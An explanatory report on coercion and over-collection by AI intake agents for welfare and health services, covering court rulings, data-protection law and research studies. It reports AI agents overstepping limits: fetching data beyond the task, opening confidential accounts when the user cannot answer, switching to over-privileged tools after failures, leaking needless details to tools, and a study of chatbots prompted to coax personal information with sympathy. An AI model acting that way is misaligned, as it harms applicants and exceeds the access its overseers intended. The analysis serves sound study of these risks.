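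The moral baseline settles cases only for people who already agree on what the office owes. Someone who regards welfare as a gift will see an offer where someone who regards it as a right sees a threat. Wertheimer accepted that different baselines can be useful for different issues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. For an agency running an intake agent, the sensible baseline is the eligibility rules, since they state what the agency owes. Whether a legislature was right to adopt those rules is a separate question that needs a moral baseline.

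### Offers that depend on a bad alternative

Some philosophers think offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman's example is a destitute person on an island whose only employer offers her a pittance and prevents anyone from building a boat. The job is better than starving, but Zimmerman compares it with what she could have had if the employer had not interfered.

Suppose an agency promises a decision within a week to applicants who let its AI agent log in to their bank accounts, while everyone else waits in the ordinary queue. If the ordinary queue meets the legal 30-day deadline, this is a real offer. If the agency has cut staff until that queue takes three months, an applicant who refuses gets less than she is legally entitled to, so the offer has become a threat.

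Exploitation is a different wrong from coercion. One party exploits another by using her weak position to get more out of a bargain than she would otherwise give, and can do so without threatening her or having caused the weakness. For example, the foundation might give grants only to people who let a software company train its models on their conversations. An applicant who accepts is better off than if the foundation did not exist, but the foundation gets her private conversations because she is desperate.

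The philosopher Joan McGregor would call some of these bargains coercive. In her view, a bargain is coercive if the weaker party depends on the stronger one, and the stronger one takes advantage of its influence over whether something terrible happens to the weaker party.

The remedy depends on whether the bargain is coercive or exploitative. A coerced applicant should get her benefit without the condition. Banning an exploitative bargain outright may leave the applicant with no grant, so it could be better to make the foundation change its terms.

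### Threats that an agent makes up

On Nozick's account, coercion requires that the applicant believe the threat, even if no one would carry it out. An agent that says "I need this before we can continue" about an optional question therefore threatens her with a penalty that the agency never adopted.

For Nozick, coercion also has to succeed. If an applicant refuses a demand and loses her benefit, the attempt to coerce her failed. Some philosophers therefore distinguish coercion, which happens to people who give in, from coerciveness, which is a feature of the demand. Coerciveness is more useful for checking an agent, because refusals show up in the records as closed cases, but applications completed under pressure look like any others.

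### *Wyman v. James*: a home visit as the price of welfare

In 1969 Barbara James lived in New York City with her two-year-old son and received Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the cash programme that TANF later replaced. When a caseworker wrote to announce a home visit, James offered to supply relevant information anywhere but in her home, and the city stopped her benefits.

In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6-3 that New York City could end a mother's welfare aid because she refused a caseworker's home visit. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but the majority held that the visit was not a search and was "not forced or compelled", since no visit would take place if she refused. She would lose her aid, but the majority thought this no different from never having applied. It compared her to a taxpayer who refuses to prove a deduction and so pays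 more tax. The majority also found that the visit would be reasonable even if it were a search, because the city gave written notice and its rules forbade forced entry and snooping.

The majority measured James's situation against a life without welfare, while Justice Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, started from the position of a mother who qualified for benefits and had offered to prove it. He argued that her situation would resemble a tax audit only if the tax authority insisted on entering the homes of people who claimed a deduction for a child. He also noted that the Court had earlier protected a warehouse owner who received a suspended $100 fine for refusing a fire inspection, whereas James lost the only income she and her son had.

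James had also complained that caseworkers pressed people on their relationships, beliefs and behaviour when eligibility did not depend on the answers. The majority replied that she could make the same complaint about an interview held anywhere else, or about a census, and said she wanted to receive support "upon her own informational terms". This reply matters most for intake agents, because it suggests the Fourth Amendment offers little protection against unnecessary questions. American applicants must instead rely on narrower rules, such as the Medicaid limit on what a state may require.

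### *Lebron*: consent under threat of losing benefits

Florida went further in 2011 and required every adult applicant for TANF to pass a urine drug test. Luis Lebron, a Navy veteran and student raising a five-year-old son, signed the consent form, then changed his mind and refused the test. The state denied him benefits, although he met every other condition.

Florida defended its drug tests for TANF applicants by arguing that the program is voluntary and that applicants had agreed to be tested. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, rejected this argument in *Lebron v. Secretary of the Florida Department of Children and Families* (2014). It held that submitting to a test to keep a benefit is not the kind of consent that makes a search reasonable, and that a state may not use a condition on welfare to obtain what it may not demand directly. Florida also had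 to show a special need for the tests, and it could not. Its own 1998 study had found less drug use among TANF applicants than in the state's general population.

The two rulings are compatible because everyone in *Lebron* agreed that a urine test is a search, while the Supreme Court had held that a home visit is not. An agent's questions are more like the home visit than the urine test. *Lebron* would help an applicant more if an agent demanded something courts treat as a search, such as the contents of her phone, which some immigration authorities require from asylum seekers.

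### India's Aadhaar judgment and the Jharkhand experiment

Aadhaar is India's national identity number, which the government links to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. Section 7 of the Aadhaar Act of 2016 lets the government require it from anyone who wants subsidies or welfare. According to the official headnote in the Supreme Court of India's *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), enrolment for those people "assumes the character of compulsory enrolment".

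Four of the five judges upheld the Act anyway. They accepted that people had no real choice and asked whether the intrusion was proportionate, weighing what they saw as a small amount of identity data against the food and other support the scheme delivers to poor people. According to ThePrint's *The lazy person’s guide to the Supreme Court’s landmark Aadhaar judgment*, the Court also struck down a clause that let private companies demand Aadhaar details as proof of identity. The judgment therefore kept the demand for welfare recipients, who cannot go elsewhere, while removing it for private customers, who often can.

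The majority considered it unproven that the checks excluded eligible people. Better evidence has since come from the state of Jharkhand, where the government required fingerprint checks before people could collect subsidised food. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on these reforms, covering about 15 million recipients. The state introduced the checks earlier in some randomly chosen areas than in others, so the researchers could compare them.

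The checks alone did not reduce leakage, meaning grain that the government supplied but households never received. People who had not previously linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less food. Later the state used the fingerprint machines' records to cut the grain it sent to shops. Leakage then fell substantially, but genuine households also received less. In total, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

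Between 2016 and 2018, Jharkhand also cancelled the ration cards of what it called ghost beneficiaries. The Wire reports that in a sample survey by the same economists, close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to genuine households. *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, by Drèze and co-authors, calls the economists' summary of the experiment misleading and argues that the later crackdown was too short-lived to change the paper's verdict of "pain without gain".

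These systems were fingerprint machines and databases, not AI agents, but the results bear on coercion. Indian law gave these households a right to the grain, so the baseline for judging coercion included it. The state then required a fingerprint to collect the grain, and in its original form that requirement did not achieve its defenders' stated purpose.

### Consent in European law

Under Recital 43 of the EU's GDPR, consent should not count as a legal ground for using personal data where there is a clear imbalance of power between the parties, particularly where a public authority is asking. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, concluded in its 2020 guidelines on consent that public authorities will usually need a different ground.

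The guidelines do leave some room for consent. In one example, a landowner needs permits from both her municipality and her province, which ask her for the same information. The two authorities offer to merge her files if she agrees, and will process both applications as usual if she doesn't. Her consent is valid because refusing would only mean some duplicate paperwork. An agent that handles several benefits could offer to share answers between them on the same terms.

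Benefits offices usually rely on a legal duty or a public task to collect personal data. This is more honest than a consent box that nobody can leave unticked, but it removes the right to refuse. A person who has consented can withdraw at any time. If the agency relies on a public task, she can only object, and the agency can override her objection by showing compelling grounds. If it relies on a legal duty, she cannot object at all. Her protection then depends on whether the law authorises the demand and whether the data are necessary.

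### Ireland's Public Services Card

That protection can be weak in practice, as in Ireland. To get a Public Services Card, people must register with the Department of Social Protection, which creates a digital template of their face and compares it with others. Anyone who refuses cannot use the department's services, including welfare payments. By 2021 the department held templates for 70% of the population.

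The Irish regulator has ruled on the card twice. In 2019 it found that the department had no legal basis for issuing the card for people's dealings with other public bodies. The department appealed, then withdrew the appeal and reached an agreement with the regulator, which they published in 2021. The regulator examined the facial templates in a separate inquiry. According to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces conclusion of investigation into use of facial matching technology* (2025), the department had not identified a valid legal basis for collecting them, had therefore kept them unlawfully and had not properly informed people. The regulator fined it €550,000, roughly 16 cents for each person whose facial template it held, and gave it nine months to find a legal basis or stop.

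Ireland's Department of Social Protection had collected face biometrics for about 15 years, according to PILA's *Irish Council for Civil Liberties calls for the immediate deletion* (2025). The council wanted people to have other ways to prove who they are. The department challenged the data regulator's 2025 decision and said its use of the data was legal, according to Biometric Update's *DSP challenges Irish data regulator’s fine, says processing face biometrics is legal*.

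The regulator's complaint was that the law behind the registration scheme was not clear and precise enough, and it stressed that it did not object to the scheme in principle. Ireland could therefore fix the problem by passing a better law and still require people to provide facial images to receive their pensions. That would make the requirement lawful, but someone who thinks the state owes people their pensions anyway, and that a passport is enough to prove identity, would still call it coercive.

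### The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerability

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or another.

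Many applicants for welfare would count as vulnerable, since the Act's preamble mentions people living in extreme poverty. The ban can apply even if the deployer does not intend the harm. But an agent that asks a hungry applicant one irrelevant question probably does too little harm for the ban to apply, even if it breaks the GDPR.

A more serious case would be an agent telling an undocumented mother that her child can get food aid only if she gives the father's address. If she gives it because she needs the food, the agent has used her poverty to get an answer she would otherwise have withheld. The father is also seriously harmed if immigration officers then use the address to detain him.

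Even here, a court would have to decide what "distorting" means. The neighbouring ban on manipulative techniques refers to impairing a person's ability to make an informed decision, but the ban on exploiting vulnerability doesn't. If courts read that requirement into the ban on exploiting vulnerability, it would cover a mother who had believed a false statement, but perhaps not one who knew exactly what she was giving up and saw no alternative. That reading would exclude much of classic coercion, which works on well-informed people.

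A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

### May taxpayers set conditions?

The majority in *Wyman* argued that people who give to charity expect to know how the recipient uses their money, and that the public may expect the same. This is a good argument for checking that money reaches the people it is meant for. New York gave two examples of useful home visits, one of which uncovered child abuse.

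But that does not mean taxpayers may attach any condition they like. In a 2013 case about foreign-aid grants, the US Supreme Court said that the government may set conditions that define what a programme pays for, but may not use the money as leverage over what recipients do outside it. That was a free-speech case, and the judges in *Lebron* found it of little help to Florida. Applied to intake, the same distinction would allow an income limit, since it defines who the programme is for, but not a condition about an applicant's church donations.

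Justice William Douglas, who also dissented in *Wyman*, asked whether the Court would have taken the same approach to a rich farmer receiving payments for not growing crops. In 1969, almost 129,000 farmers received federal payments of $5,000 or more. If receiving public money justifies scrutiny, it justifies scrutiny of these farmers too.

Intrusive conditions can also waste taxpayers' money. The ACLU of Florida (2014), part of the civil liberties group that brought Lebron's case, cites a 2012 review that found Florida spent more reimbursing people for drug tests than it saved by screening out the few who failed.

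### Do honest applicants lose anything?

Florida's figures cast doubt on the other common defence, that somebody who tells the truth has nothing to fear from an extra question. In the nearly four months before a court suspended the scheme, 4,046 applicants took the drug test and 108 (2.67%) tested positive. Another 2,306 people who were otherwise eligible did not complete their applications and submit a test result.

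Nobody recorded why the 2,306 applicants stopped. Some may have been drug users, whom the state wanted to deter. But the state's earlier study had found drug use among only about 5% of applicants, so most of them were probably not users. Applicants had to pay $24 to $45 for the test in advance, and the state returned the money only if they passed. The most a family of two could receive was $241 a month.

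An honest person can fail a check through no fault of her own, as did the Jharkhand families whose cards the state cancelled. A true answer can also harm her. A woman hiding from a violent husband takes a risk every time another database records her address, and a man with HIV may not want the council to know. Privacy International's *Stage 1*, a campaign group's account of applying for benefits, argues that repeated personal questions and constant suspicion discourage people from claiming what the law allows them. Honesty doesn't reduce these harms, because they come from disclosing the information itself.

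### A test for intake questions

An agency can check each item that its agent requests by answering four questions:

1. **Entitlement.** If the applicant meets the eligibility rules, does the agency owe her the benefit?
2. **Necessity.** Does the agency need this item to decide her case correctly, or would something less revealing do?
3. **Consequence.** What happens if she doesn't provide it, including to the speed of her case and to her other benefits?
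4. **Alternative.** Can she get the same benefit, in about the same time, without providing it?

A demand for information is coercive if the agency owes the applicant the benefit, the agency doesn't need the information, refusing would make her lose something she can't do without, and she has no other way to get it. If the agency needs the information, the demand is compulsory but not coercive, though the agency must still have legal authority to make it. If the agency doesn't owe her the benefit, the remaining concern is exploitation.

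| What the agent asks for | Owed? | Needed? | If she refuses | Other route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of income for food aid | Yes, if she qualifies | Yes | Nobody can decide her case | Payslip or employer's letter | Compulsory, not coercive |
| Three months of bank statements after a payslip has settled her income | Yes | No | Her case closes | None | Coercive |
| Access to her bank account for a decision in one week | Yes | No | She waits up to 30 days, as the law allows | The ordinary application | An offer, unless the ordinary route runs late |
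| Her rent, on a Medicaid application, in words that make the question sound required | Yes | No | Nothing, but she thinks her case will stop | She can skip it but doesn't know | Coercive through a false threat |
| Permission to train a company's model on her conversation, for a charity's grant | No | No | No grant | None | Exploitative |

A human channel counts as an alternative only if it is reasonably quick and the official there doesn't insist on the same item.

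The agency has to answer these questions before it launches the agent, because applicants usually don't know which facts the rules require and so can't tell which of the agent's questions are necessary. If the agency is unsure whether it needs an item, it should make the item optional and have the agent tell applicants it is optional before asking for it.

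## Do AI agents collect more than they need?

In laboratory tests, AI agents often collect more than they need. They can get people to say more than they would on a form or to a human interviewer, or they can retrieve more information from records than the task requires. It is much less certain how far live intake agents do either, because researchers have mostly studied volunteers with little at stake or agents working on invented records.

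### Agents that interview for an institution

Developers build most chatbots to help their users. *YIELD* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) defines a different kind, the information elicitation agent, which questions people to serve an institution's purposes. The paper's examples are academic interviews, court proceedings and journalism, but a benefits agent that questions applicants also fits the definition.

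To train such agents, the researchers assembled 2,281 conversations between people: 1,383 oral histories, 621 court dialogues, 148 academic interviews and 129 journalistic ones. None is a benefits interview. In one form of training, software picks out the names, places, dates and similar items in each answer, and the question gets a point for every item not mentioned before. It also gets a share of the points from later answers, which shrinks by 10% with each further question. The model then learns to imitate the human interviewers, with more weight on questions that scored higher than expected at that stage of the conversation.

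Suppose an interviewer's questions are scored by how much new information they draw out. If a woman asked about her rent answers "$800", the question earns one point. If she answers "$800, to my cousin Luis in Fresno, since my husband left in March", it earns about four, although a benefits office needed only the rent. But in an eligibility interview, an answer matters only if it could change the decision.

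De Lima and Yang call this reward minimal and recommend that systems of this kind practise data minimisation. But their three automatic measures of a good interviewer have the same gap, because none directly penalises an agent for asking about something the institution doesn't need. Conformity measures how closely the agent's questions resemble those of human interviewers, progression how far the conversation keeps moving to new subjects, and the turn-length ratio how much longer the answers are than the questions. In the oral histories, answers were on average 3.2 times as long as questions. A good eligibility question, such as "Is your rent at least $800?", gets a one-word answer and would score badly on this ratio.

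The trained models wrote short questions much like the human ones. The researchers tested the models only on writing the next question in recorded conversations, so the results don't show that live respondents would tell the models more.

In a follow-up, *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) asked 11 language models whether given pieces of information were worth pursuing for a stated purpose. Most pairs of models agreed only weakly or moderately, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.6. In one example, a Llama model rated an argument about multi-party politics as certain to be worth pursuing in a debate on collectivism, while all three Qwen models put the probability at or near zero. An agency that lets the model choose the subjects of an interview therefore partly leaves that choice to the model's supplier. An open-ended interview need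 not lead to any particular decision, as De Lima and Yang point out, but an eligibility interview does, so the agency can list the subjects beforehand.

### A trial of four chatbot styles

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested what happens when a chatbot tries to collect personal details. They randomly assigned 502 paid online volunteers to one of 12 chatbots, which combined four conversational styles with three models. The volunteers could talk about anything and were told beforehand only that the study was about their experience with the chatbot. Software counted the personal details in each conversation across 103 categories, from names to credit card numbers.

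The researchers also checked whether people had told the truth by comparing some of their answers with what they had told the recruitment site. The last column of the table shows which chatbots the 40 people with confirmed false details talked to.

| Style | What the chatbot did | Personal details collected | People who gave false details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Answered as usual, with no instruction to collect anything | Close to none in most conversations | 3 |
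| Direct | Openly asked for personal details at every turn | The most, level with the user-benefit style | 16 |
| User-benefit | Dealt with the person's request, then asked | The most, level with the direct style | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Also offered sympathy, stories about other people and assurances of confidentiality | Fewer than the direct style, but significantly more than the ordinary chatbot | 4 |

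The direct and user-benefit styles collected the most information, but people rated both as riskier for their privacy than the other two. They expressed discomfort in about a third of the direct conversations and a fifth of the user-benefit ones. "I felt like I was being interrogated," one wrote. The reciprocal style collected less, but apparently more of it was true. Nobody reported discomfort with it, and people trusted it about as much as the ordinary chatbot.

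An applicant for benefits is worse off than these volunteers under either approach. The volunteers could protect themselves by inventing a name or staying vague, but an applicant who lies to a benefits office risks losing her benefit or being accused of fraud. She is also less likely to ask herself why the agent needs to know something if it sounds sympathetic. Agencies can't solve this by making their agents cold, because a frightened applicant may need some warmth to explain her situation at all. A friendly manner becomes a problem when the agent asks for information the agency doesn't need.

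Zhan and colleagues also gave 50 other people an optional form, which promised a more personalised chat in return for their details. Only 24% filled in any of it. With two of the chatbots that collected the most personal details, 93% and 97.5% of people disclosed something, and they answered more than four in five of the chatbots' requests. People told the chatbots about illnesses and family members, but answered the form's open question with replies such as "I like country music". The three people who completed the whole form all gave false information.

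The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of conversation. The form said that every answer was optional and had a button to continue without answering, whereas the chatbots just asked. Some of the gap may come from that notice, which would be useful to know when designing a Medicaid agent that must let applicants skip certain questions. An experiment in which the chatbot also said "you don't have to answer this" would test this.

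The ordinary chatbots seldom asked for personal details. A short set of instructions changed their behaviour, which in a benefits service would be written by the deployer or its contractor. The models followed these instructions unevenly. The smaller Mistral model often stopped asking after two or three exchanges, while the largest Llama model tended to ask several personal questions at once and collected significantly more than the other two.

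### AI interviewers and human ones

An AI interviewer can easily ask extra questions. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a trained person or an AI system, using the same topic and guide. The median interview lasted about 28 minutes in both groups, but the AI asked an average of 31 questions and the human interviewers asked 14. The students wrote 65% more text for the AI.

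The human interviewers took about 39 seconds to read each answer and write the next question, and the AI took three. Over a whole interview, that adds up to roughly nine minutes for the human and a minute and a half for the AI. There is therefore little reason for an agent to skip a follow-up, although each one still takes up the applicant's time.

The researchers' settings also affected how many questions the AI asked. They allowed it a fixed number of follow-ups per topic, up to 44 questions in all, and seven of the 20 AI interviews reached that limit.

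Both groups had a button to skip questions. Five of the 20 students interviewed by AI used it, 22 times in all, and nobody interviewed by a human did. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may be less awkward, that students treated the AI interview more like a survey, or that the repeated follow-ups annoyed them. If the first explanation is right, an agent could make it easier for applicants to withhold information they aren't required to give, as long as the agency offers a skip button and doesn't treat skipping as a refusal to cooperate.

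In *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), most respondents said they were at least as comfortable discussing sensitive topics, such as personal finances and crime, with an AI as with a human, though their comfort is weak evidence of how much they disclosed.

People also volunteer details that nobody asked for. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews, and the study confirmed that they often shared more identifying information than the questions needed. Some participants could then edit their answers with an AI tool that flagged names, places, dates and employers. Their edits significantly reduced the identifying details, but the answers remained about as relevant and clear as those of people who could not edit, so much of what they had disclosed was unnecessary for the interview.

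An agent can also record something the person never said. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) reports a small test with ten intake sessions by AI and six by clinicians. The AI filled in answers on topics nobody had raised, and did so 2.5 times as often as the clinicians. It always recorded that the person did not have the characteristic, and it was right about 95% of the time. This spares the person a question, but a benefits agent that recorded "no disability" without asking could cost an applicant money.

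### Fetching more than the task requires

In *PrivacyPeek*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested what agents take from records by giving ten agents 1,182 tasks in 16 fields, including health care, finance and government, all with invented data. For each task, they first set a minimum scope, which includes only the items the agent needs to complete the task correctly. This applies the idea of a minimum data set to a task instead of an eligibility decision.

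In one task, the agent needs only a patient's blood glucose and one other laboratory value. The same tool lets it request those two fields or the whole record, which also contains the patient's national identity number and home address. Other tasks give the agent opportunities to collect too much, such as by loading years of readings when the user asked for today's, opening a file marked confidential, or fetching shopping records that would reveal a pregnancy.

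The main measure, the content exposure rate, is the share of tasks in which a tool returned at least one personal item outside the minimum scope. It ranged from 6.77% to 51.95%. The table shows six of the ten agents. Its last column gives the rate after the researchers added an instruction to avoid unnecessary data, which they tested on five of the ten.

| Model behind the agent | Tasks completed | Tasks with excess data | With a privacy instruction |
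|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.3% | 10.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 29.4% | 16.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% | Not tested |

Agents that completed more tasks generally fetched more excess data, with a rank correlation of 0.818 across the ten agents. Part of the reason could be that an agent that gives up early has little chance to over-collect, but over-collection rates varied almost as widely among completed tasks, from 7.6% to 53.9%. The link isn't inevitable, since GPT-5.1 completed nearly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 but fetched excess data in well under half as many.

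An agent can also disclose data it fetched earlier. After each task, the researchers asked the agent a follow-up question about a sensitive fact, and between 17% and 58% of the replies disclosed it. Some of these replies came from agents that hadn't fetched anything outside the minimum scope, so the figure doesn't only reflect over-collection. But it does show that anyone who can question the agent, such as a caseworker, may learn things that its final report leaves out.

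### Asking the person or opening the file

*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents choose to get a fact they need. Each of its 55 tasks required one missing fact, and the agent could get the same answer by asking the user, checking a public source or opening a confidential account. For example, an agent booking a taxi from an airport could ask the user which terminal they would arrive at, check a public flight tracker, or open the user's travel account, which also held passport details.

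Across five open-weight models, which anyone can download, agents opened the confidential source in an average of 30% of successful runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the lowest rate, at 10%, and Google's Gemma 4 had the highest, at 45%. When the researchers told the agents that the user couldn't reply, the average rose to 45%. The rate for gpt-oss-120b rose from 10% to 42%, so its apparent restraint had depended largely on being able to ask the user. Telling the agents that the request was urgent made almost no difference.

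The effect of an absent user matters for benefits work because much of it happens when the applicant isn't there. An agent processing files overnight would have to wait until morning to ask an applicant about her rent, but it could open her bank records at once. In this test, the agents ignored a public source that would have worked just as well. Public sources rarely hold a benefits applicant's income or rent, so an agent would often have to choose between waiting and opening the confidential file.

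### Telling others too much

An agent also discloses information when it sends a query to another service. Li and Xu (2026), in *ToolMinimize*, gave three models 20 everyday requests and examined their tool calls, which are requests to outside services such as a calendar or a weather site. Between 81% and 88% of the calls contained at least one sensitive item that the service didn't need, with an average of about one unnecessary item per call. When a user asked for help emailing a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned the user's severe anxiety and panic attacks.

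The researchers wrote the requests to include personal details, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of all tool calls leak something. But it suggests what might go wrong when an intake agent checks an applicant's statements. To confirm an applicant's rent, the agent needs to give the landlord her name and address. If it adds that she has applied for food aid because she lost her job, the landlord learns something he could use against her.

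### Why careful instructions are not enough

All three studies tested instructions telling the agents to be careful, and the results varied widely between models. In *PrivacyPeek*, the instruction cut the content exposure rate by 24 to 43% of its starting level, leaving more than half of the excess in every case. In Li and Xu's test, the share of calls with unnecessary data fell from 81.5% to 36% for GPT-4o, but only from 81% to 76% for Llama. In *PrivacySkills*, a general instruction to prefer the least intrusive source lowered the average use of confidential sources by only about one percentage point. Labels showing how intrusive each source was lowered it by seven points, and the labels and instruction together lowered it by 15.

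The models apparently had to be told both which sources were sensitive and that this should influence their choice. Even then, confidential access fell only by half, to 15%.

Li and Xu blame training that rewards models for being helpful and complete. A model that includes everything it knows is less likely to leave out something the task needs, and users notice a missing fact more readily than an unnecessary one. *PrivacyPeek* found a correlation between task completion and over-collection across ten agents, which fits this explanation but can't prove it.

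Tools also cause over-collection, and agencies control them more directly. *AskWearables* (2026) describes connectors that let AI agents read data from fitness trackers. To answer a question about last night's sleep, a connector can return six weeks of heart rates, workouts and body weights. A benefits agent would have the same problem with a payroll database that returns a person's whole employment history when the agency only needs last month's wages. Even a model with perfect judgement would collect too much from such tools, because they can't return less.

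Agencies may give agents broad access because they can't predict what a task will require. Kochar and colleagues list this among the open problems, because developers should grant an agent only minimal permissions but often don't know at the start exactly what data it will need. Data needs are easier to predict in eligibility work than in general office work, since the rules specify which facts matter.

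*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that when tools failed, agents were much more likely to choose one with more access than the task required. One of the models, GPT-5.2, chose an over-privileged tool five times without failures, then 13 and 35 times as failures increased. If an agency's income database times out, its agent could therefore turn to broader sources of data.

### From the laboratory to a benefits office

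Most of the agents in the records tests worked for the user. When a personal assistant opens its owner's travel account unnecessarily, the data at least goes first to someone she chose to trust. A benefits agent that makes the same mistake gives a public authority information that it can store, share with investigators or use against the claimant. The same error rate would therefore do more harm in a benefits office. But a benefits agent handles only a few tasks, so its deployer can test each of them, which nobody can do for an assistant that takes any request.

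These rates don't transfer to intake for essential services. Every *PrivacyPeek* task put excess data within the agent's reach, and real tasks may do so less often. The interviews also differed from intake, because the students discussing how they ask for help with their studies had no money at stake, and volunteers in the chatbot trial could leave whenever they liked. A person who needs food aid has a strong reason to answer every question, which would increase disclosure, but she might say less or abandon her application if she fears the immigration authorities.

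The choice of models is another limitation. The *ToolMinimize* test used models from 2024, the chatbot trial used small or older open-weight ones, and newer versions have replaced all the commercial models in *PrivacyPeek*. The most recent results are somewhat better. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 chose over-privileged tools less than 10% of the time overall. That test uses a different measure, so it doesn't show how newer models would score on *PrivacyPeek*. The *PrivacySkills* results, which include open-weight models released in 2026, suggest that newer models don't always avoid confidential sources. If an office handled 100,000 applications a year and its agent had one opportunity to collect excess data in each, even a 10% rate would put excess data in about 10,000 files.

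*HoosierHelp* (2026) tests agents that help people find social services. Some of its simulated users ramble, and others complain about the number of questions. Because these users follow a script, they can't show whether a real applicant would feel able to object. Most figures from live services don't measure over-collection. Kern Family Health Care counts its agent's calls and the members who renew, and the GOV.UK Chat team scores the accuracy of answers. To learn whether an intake agent over-collects, a deployer would have to compare what the agent asked for and fetched in each case with what the decision required.

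## What changes in health care and in immigration?

A deployer can test whether a food-aid agent collects too much information because the eligibility rules list the facts that matter. No such list exists for a patient with a new pain or a person seeking asylum. In health care, leaving out a question can injure the patient. In an asylum claim, officials often learn which facts matter only after they hear the story, and any answer can later count against the applicant.

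### One patient, several minimum data sets

Suppose a 29-year-old woman tells a clinic's AI agent that she has had pain low on one side of her abdomen since the morning. The agent must decide how soon someone should see her, and where. Most causes are minor, but one is ectopic pregnancy, in which an embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding. The agent must therefore ask whether she could be pregnant, a question that would be inappropriate from a housing office. Her answer determines what else it needs to know.

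| What she says next | What the agent still needs |
|---|---|
| She fainted an hour ago | Her location, so that an ambulance can reach her |
| Her period is two weeks late and she is bleeding slightly | Whether she feels faint or has pain in her shoulder, which would make this an emergency; otherwise she needs an urgent assessment that day |
| She had a period last week and now has a fever | Whether the pain is moving or getting worse, whether she is vomiting, and whether she still has her appendix |
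| She doesn't know whether she could be pregnant | A pregnancy test, or an urgent assessment if she can't take one |

The woman who fainted has the smallest minimum data set because nothing else she could tell the agent would change its advice. The woman who isn't sure has to provide more. An agent in an eligibility interview can set aside an "I don't know" and try another route to the benefit, but in triage it is dangerous to leave the question unanswered. Even a confident answer can be wrong, since some women mistake the bleeding of an ectopic pregnancy for a period.

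An eligibility agent can stop asking questions when no remaining answer could change the result, but a triage agent never reaches that point, so clinicians have to decide how much risk they will accept. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 women with a particular kind of pain have an ectopic pregnancy. An agent that doesn't ask about pregnancy must either send all 1,000 to hospital or miss 20 dangerous cases. If asking picks out 150 women, including 18 of the 20, two cases remain among the other 850. Clinicians must judge whether two is few enough, and if it isn't, the agent needs to ask more questions.

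An agent can still ask for information it does not need, such as the woman's employer and visa, which have no bearing on how urgently she needs a doctor. If she had a sprained ankle, the agent would not need to ask about pregnancy either, unless somebody wanted to prescribe a drug that could harm a foetus. A false record would be worse than an unnecessary question. In the small test of psychiatric intake, the AI recorded that people lacked characteristics that nobody had asked about. If an agent recorded "not pregnant" without asking, this woman could be sent home.

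### HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard

HIPAA's privacy rule covers US health insurers, most health care providers and the contractors that handle records for them. They must make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum necessary when they use it, disclose it, or request it from another covered organisation.

The standard doesn't apply when a provider requests a patient's records for treatment or sends them to another provider for that purpose. A doctor who had to justify each page might miss the one that mentions an allergy. The standard also doesn't cover a provider's questions to the patient, so it doesn't limit what an AI agent may ask while taking a medical history.

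A hospital has to identify which staff need which records and limit their access accordingly. An agent that books appointments should therefore not be able to open psychiatric notes, while one that takes histories may need them. An agent that takes histories and also handles billing may fetch another hospital's full record to prepare for treatment, but it must limit its request when the purpose is payment. A deployer can respect that difference only if the agent's tools distinguish between the two purposes.

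### Questions that have nothing to do with the illness

Hospitals also ask about identity, insurance and sometimes immigration status. An agent can easily mix these questions with clinical ones in one conversation, and a frightened patient can't tell which ones affect her care. A hospital could keep the clinical questions separate from the others.

| Question | Why the hospital asks | When to ask | If the patient declines |
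|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms, medicines, possible pregnancy | To decide on care | First | Staff explain the risk and treat her on what they know |
| Name and date of birth | To find the right record | Once the record would help | Emergency treatment goes ahead without it |
| Insurance and income | To arrange payment | After urgent care is under way | She may have to pay the bill herself |
| Immigration status | To check entitlement to some kinds of cover, or because state law requires the question | Apart from the clinical conversation | Her care continues |

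Since 1986, the federal Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act has barred Medicare-participating hospitals with emergency departments from delaying a screening examination or stabilising treatment to ask about payment or insurance. Some states, however, require questions about immigration status. Florida has required hospitals that accept Medicaid to ask about it since 2023, and Texas adopted a similar requirement in 2024. Florida lets patients decline to answer, and Texas hospitals must tell patients that the answer won't affect their care. If an AI agent asks the question without that explanation, the patient may leave before describing her pain.

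### What trials of AI intake measured

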